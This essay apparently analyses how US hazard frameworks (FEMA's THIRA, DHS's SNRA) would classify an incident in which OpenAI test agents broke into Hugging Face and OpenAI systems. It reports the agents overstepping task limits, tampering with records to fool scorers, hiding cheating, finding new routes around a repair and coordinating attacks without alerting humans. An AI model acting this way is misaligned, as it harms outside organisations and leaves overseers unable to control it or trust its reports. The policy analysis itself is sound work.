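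So "unintended failure" is a fair description of OpenAI's test but a poor one of the agents. Someone who reads only that an AI system "failed" would expect the trouble to end once engineers repaired the broken part. After the agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July, OpenAI's security staff blocked one route and rebuilt the affected service, which also erased the message board. But by 8 July a new set of agents had found another way to leave messages.

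Those new agents couldn't read the old messages, so they probably weren't trying to get around the repair. They faced the same kind of exercises and found a route that was still open. The result for the people defending the system was much the same as if the agents had evaded the repair on purpose.

The word "foreseeable" in California's suit doesn't rule out the accident label, because people can foresee harm without wanting it, and the lexicon explicitly includes negligence among the causes of accidental hazards. If the court accepts the state's account, OpenAI will resemble the plant manager who disconnected a leak alarm to keep production going. The allegation that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous is closer to recklessness than carelessness, but reckless harm can still be classed as accidental. The label would change if someone at OpenAI had wanted Hugging Face hacked, but California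 blames a company culture that put growth ahead of safety.

OpenAI did ask its agents to hack something, which makes the case slightly harder to classify as an accident. But if a fire brigade burns an empty house for practice and the fire spreads to the house next door, the spread is an accident, even though the brigade lit the fire on purpose. OpenAI also told its agents clearly that only the specified method would count. The imaginary water company was more careless when it told its system to earn as much as possible from the dam, but a careless instruction is an error, so the flood would still be an accident.

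The hardest question is whether "nobody" includes the AI system. The lexicon defines intent as a state of mind or a desire to achieve an objective. Many agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and then carried on. One noted that its task was impossible and that its peers were attacking, and concluded "We should continue." If an employee had written that, a prosecutor would use it as evidence of intent.

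On a strict reading, intent requires a mind, and nobody has shown that these agents have one. On a looser reading, intent requires only choosing an action because of its expected result, which the agents did. The looser reading has a precedent in law, which treats companies as having intentions without supposing that they have minds. By that standard, what the agents did was not an accident, just as a burglar who breaks a window to reach the jewellery doesn't break it by accident, even though he has no wish for a broken window.

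Still, FEMA's human-caused group requires an adversary, and DHS's definition of an adversary leaves out machines, so whether the agents intended anything doesn't affect the classification. The argument for the accident group therefore holds, as long as "nobody" means no person or organisation. It holds partly because officials in 2010 had no reason to consider software that chooses its own route to a goal.

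### The argument for calling it an attack

The argument for putting the agents in the adversarial group is based on their behaviour. They pursued an objective, looked for other routes when something blocked them, divided up the work and sometimes falsified records. California says in its complaint that OpenAI's models can take "destructive, deceptive, and adversarial actions" to complete their tasks, though it doesn't discuss hazard groups.

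The evidence of concealment is mixed. At least 20% of the agents that Wijk and colleagues studied showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7% managed it on a small scale. They were nearly always trying to fool the automated scorer. Agents also often reasoned about getting past automated security checks, but the investigators found little reasoning about hiding from people. This is less sinister than hiding from people would be, but engineers still can't take the records at face value.

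Of the 533 agents already using the message board when the attack on a company's servers began, more than 90% soon joined it. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did. A few agents refused to take part, and the attackers still observed some limits. When one proposed emailing the owner of some private data, another vetoed the idea as manipulation of a real person.

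One objection is that the adversarial entries describe people. The background sheets in *Strategic National Risk Assessment* (2015), for instance, limit the two cyber entries to human attackers. But DHS could add AI systems to the definition in a single line, so the group's current scope doesn't show what it ought to cover.

A more practical objection is that police and courts can't do much to software. California's suit names two OpenAI organisations and leaves room for up to 100 more defendants, but none of them will be an AI agent. The nearest equivalent to prison is taking a model out of use, as OpenAI did with the one mainly responsible.

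Threats of punishment seem to affect such systems, though not always usefully. In their reasoning, the agents treated disqualification as a real loss, and many responded by working on ways to hide their cheating. Human criminals also hide evidence, but the threat of prison at least deters some people from crime.

The "adversarial" label could also lead officials to suspect the wrong party. Cilluffo and Sellers (2026), in *The president has called for AI leadership. Here's the mission*, discuss unauthorised actions by American AI models, including a Google model that got into three real companies during testing. They also warn about Chinese developers and people who misuse AI. Both concerns are reasonable, and the article keeps them separate. But an official who saw all of these threats labelled "adversarial" might assume that a foreign government was behind an incident that began in a California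 company's test. One article can't show how often that would happen.

In its complaint, California objects to accounts that evoke science fiction about "rogue" AI, because it holds that the attack resulted from OpenAI's own decisions. If officials treat the AI system as the adversary, the company that ran it can look like another victim. The agents did break into OpenAI's systems as well, but OpenAI had chosen to run the tests without its usual safeguards.

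### Three other answers

Officials could create a fourth group, which could have its own experts and methods. There are precedents for this. The 2015 assessment added a cross-cutting category for power failures and large urban fires, and RAND gave AI its own entry among global catastrophes.

It is hard to decide what belongs in a fourth group. If the group is "AI", it will include a hospital's faulty transcription software and a criminal who asks a chatbot for help, neither of which needs a new group. Cilluffo and Sellers point out that an AI agent controlling a power plant's equipment could fail, exceed its authority or fall under an adversary's control. A failure would already count as an accident, and an adversary taking control would count as an attack. Only an agent that exceeded its authority would need the fourth group, which might then contain just one entry.

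A double label would keep the AI system in the technological group, based on the hazard's origin, and add a note that its behaviour is adaptive. DHS tied adaptive risk to human intent in 2010, so this would mean separating adaptation from intent. There is good reason to do so even without AI, because some natural hazards also change in response to defences without any intent, as bacteria do when they evolve resistance to antibiotics.

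A double label takes more work because someone has to gather evidence that a system tries other routes. A busy official may also copy the group into a summary and leave out the note. Adaptiveness varies in degree, and a system that tries one alternative and gives up is much easier to contain than one that keeps going for days.

The simplest answer is to leave out the cause and list the effect, such as "three-day power outage" or "loss of hospital records". THIRA's targets for shelter and power restoration already depend only on effects. Cilluffo and Sellers take a similar approach to part of the problem when they call for essential services that can recover when AI "fails, is compromised, or must be disconnected". A hospital that can work from paper records for a week is better prepared for all of these. But that preparation doesn't help anyone work out how often an AI system will delete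 electronic records, or how to stop it.

### How the five answers compare

A good classification should give a hazard one clear place, lead analysts to a suitable way of estimating it, bring in the right agency, and suggest countermeasures that work. These four tests aren't official, and the verdicts in the table are judgements.

| Answer | One clear place | Estimation | Agency | Countermeasures |
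|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accident group | Yes, but it needs a new entry | Poor | Fair | Fair |
| Adversarial group | No, under current definitions | Fair | Fair | Fair |
| Fourth group | Yes, once someone defines it | Good | None exists yet | Good |
| Technological and adaptive | Yes, but it needs a new entry | Good | Fair | Good |
| No cause label | Doesn't need one | Poor | Good for relief only | Good for relief only |

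The accident group fits such a system worst in how it estimates risk. Engineers often assume that separate machines fail independently, but agents that share what they learn can fail together. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 isolated agents, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking into another company. On average, one will get in. If the agents can share what they learn, that one success could let in all 10,000. Something like this happened on 11 July, when one agent found a way to attack Hugging Face, another confirmed that it worked, and hundreds more joined in.

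The same problem affects estimates of how much a safeguard will help. OpenAI found that one model's tendency to break into infrastructure during these exercises could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the instructions and controls used for ChatGPT customers. A proportional drop would have cut 700 attackers to seven, but the damage might not have fallen by the same factor, because seven agents could still have found a way in.

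Under the adversarial label, analysts would at least know to expect the system to respond to defences. But they would probably consult intelligence officers, whose experience is with people, and use an assessment that doesn't model changing tactics. If the label were "technological, adaptive", they would have reason to test the system repeatedly and see what it does after each new defence, much as the officials in the two-site example needed to know where their opponent would go next.

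No classification of the break-in leads to a good choice of agency, because no agency has the whole job. If it was an accident, it needed investigators like the federal ones who examine plane crashes. METR's investigators were there at OpenAI's invitation, whereas an airline can't choose which questions crash investigators may ask. The Attorney General of California alleges that OpenAI refused to give the state detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office.

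The police had a reasonable claim to be involved early on. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents. In the meantime, it made sense to look for a human attacker. Any label officials choose on the first day of such an incident should therefore be provisional.

The double label helps most in choosing countermeasures. Someone thinking about accidents would repair the weak points, and someone thinking about attackers would add guards and monitoring. OpenAI has done some of both, and it is also training its models to stop when a task is broken and to distrust instructions from other agents that lack authority. This training changes what the system tries to do, an option that defenders don't have in the same way with a terrorist.

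According to the records, the 198 exercises that no model had solved made up 22% of the set but 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the message board. Removing them, or rewarding agents for reporting that they were stuck, might have prevented much of the trouble. Investigators looking only for a security flaw or a culprit would not think of either measure.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes a similar approach. METR wants investigators to ask what "motives" drove the agents' misbehaviour and how training and deployment produced them. This differs from investigating a cracked dam, where engineers don't ask about motives, and from investigating a crime, where detectives do ask about them but can't retrain the suspect.

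"Technological and adaptive" is the best of the five. If a form has room for only one label, the accident group is the better choice, because it fits the existing definitions and keeps attention on the people who built and ran the system. People using that label would have to remember that past failures may be a poor guide to future ones. A fourth group could become the better choice if such incidents grow common enough to justify their own agency.

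### The break-in under the SNRA and THIRA

The SNRA entry closest to the Hugging Face break-in is the one for cyber attacks on data. The table shows whether the break-in meets the 2011 rules.

| Rule | Does the break-in meet it? |
|---|---|
| A distinct beginning and end | Yes for the attack itself; less clearly for the activity that led to it |
| An explicit link to homeland security | Probably, since DHS works on cyber security |
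| A civilian target | Yes |
| Serious damage to the integrity or availability of data | Doubtful, since the agents mainly wanted to read data |
| At least $1 billion in losses | No sign of it in OpenAI's account |
| A human attacker who caused it intentionally | No |

The break-in would be too small to qualify, but so would most cyber attacks by people, so the size requirement has little to do with AI. The requirement for a human attacker is more important because it would exclude the break-in however much damage the agents did.

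The entry for cyber attacks on infrastructure doesn't fit the break-in either, because it has the same rule about human attackers and requires a death or $100 million in losses. The break-in does fit the definition of the accident group, which covers unintended harm, but none of the group's four entries is about software. DHS advised planners to consider other technological hazards where appropriate, so they could add an entry.

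THIRA is more flexible. A hazard has to be realistic and significantly affect the community. After the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, it is hard to call an AI system that breaks into other organisations' computers unrealistic. But that break-in didn't leave any town without power, water or medical care, so a county that copied it unchanged into its THIRA would have no targets to set.

A state could reasonably plan for a worse incident. The complaint alleges that OpenAI's agents also gained access to foreign government databases containing health information. The agents could do the same to an American health department, and if they damaged its records, hospitals might have to turn patients away. That scenario would be significant enough to list.

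How planners classified an AI system acting against its operators would depend on whether they followed the examples or the definitions in FEMA's guide. The guide gives cyber attacks as an example of a human-caused hazard, so planners who followed the examples would put the AI system in that group. Under the definitions, they would look for an adversary, find none and classify the hazard as technological. The definitions are the better basis, because the examples date from a time when every cyber attack had a person behind it.

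### Changing one fact at a time

If a person had ordered the break-in, the hazard would be human-caused under THIRA, and the FBI would have someone to look for. The break-in would also satisfy the SNRA's rule about human attackers, because the entry covers every type of cyber weapon and the agents would be one. But it would still be too small for the entry. It might also count as espionage, which the analysts left out, if the person only wanted to copy private data.

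A case would be harder to classify if a person had ordered only some of the attacks. If a criminal told the agents to attack one company and they then attacked a second to pursue a goal he hadn't given them, the first break-in would be misuse and the second would look more like loss of control. Officials could reasonably record a single human-caused event, since stopping the criminal in time would have prevented both break-ins, but they shouldn't assume that arresting him afterwards would stop the agents.

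Suppose nobody ordered the break-in, but the agents destroyed enough data to cost companies $1 billion. The event would meet the SNRA's threshold, but the list would have no entry for it. If the agents had instead caused a dam failure that killed one person, the event could have been listed as an accidental dam failure. To count as a national-level cyber event, the Hugging Face break-in would have needed both a person who ordered it and $1 billion in damage to data.

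Finally, suppose the behaviour had spread slowly, with no clear start. This is the smallest change, because the real incident was partly like that. The attack on Hugging Face lasted less than three days, but OpenAI traced the first message between agents to 12 May and found them inside its own systems on 19 July, 68 days later. An analyst could defend either period as the length of the incident. The longer one looks more like the persistent cyber risk that the SNRA's analysts found hard to fit into a list of separate events.

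Counting incidents separately could also hide the problem. California says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If 80 such incidents cost $20 million each, the total would be $1.6 billion, but each would fall far below the $1 billion threshold. The SNRA would leave out all 80, as it leaves out car accidents.

THIRA works better for a problem that starts slowly, because planners describe one scenario and don't have to say when the whole problem began. A county could plan for the morning when staff at its emergency call centre find that an AI system has locked them out, even if the system had been gaining access for months.
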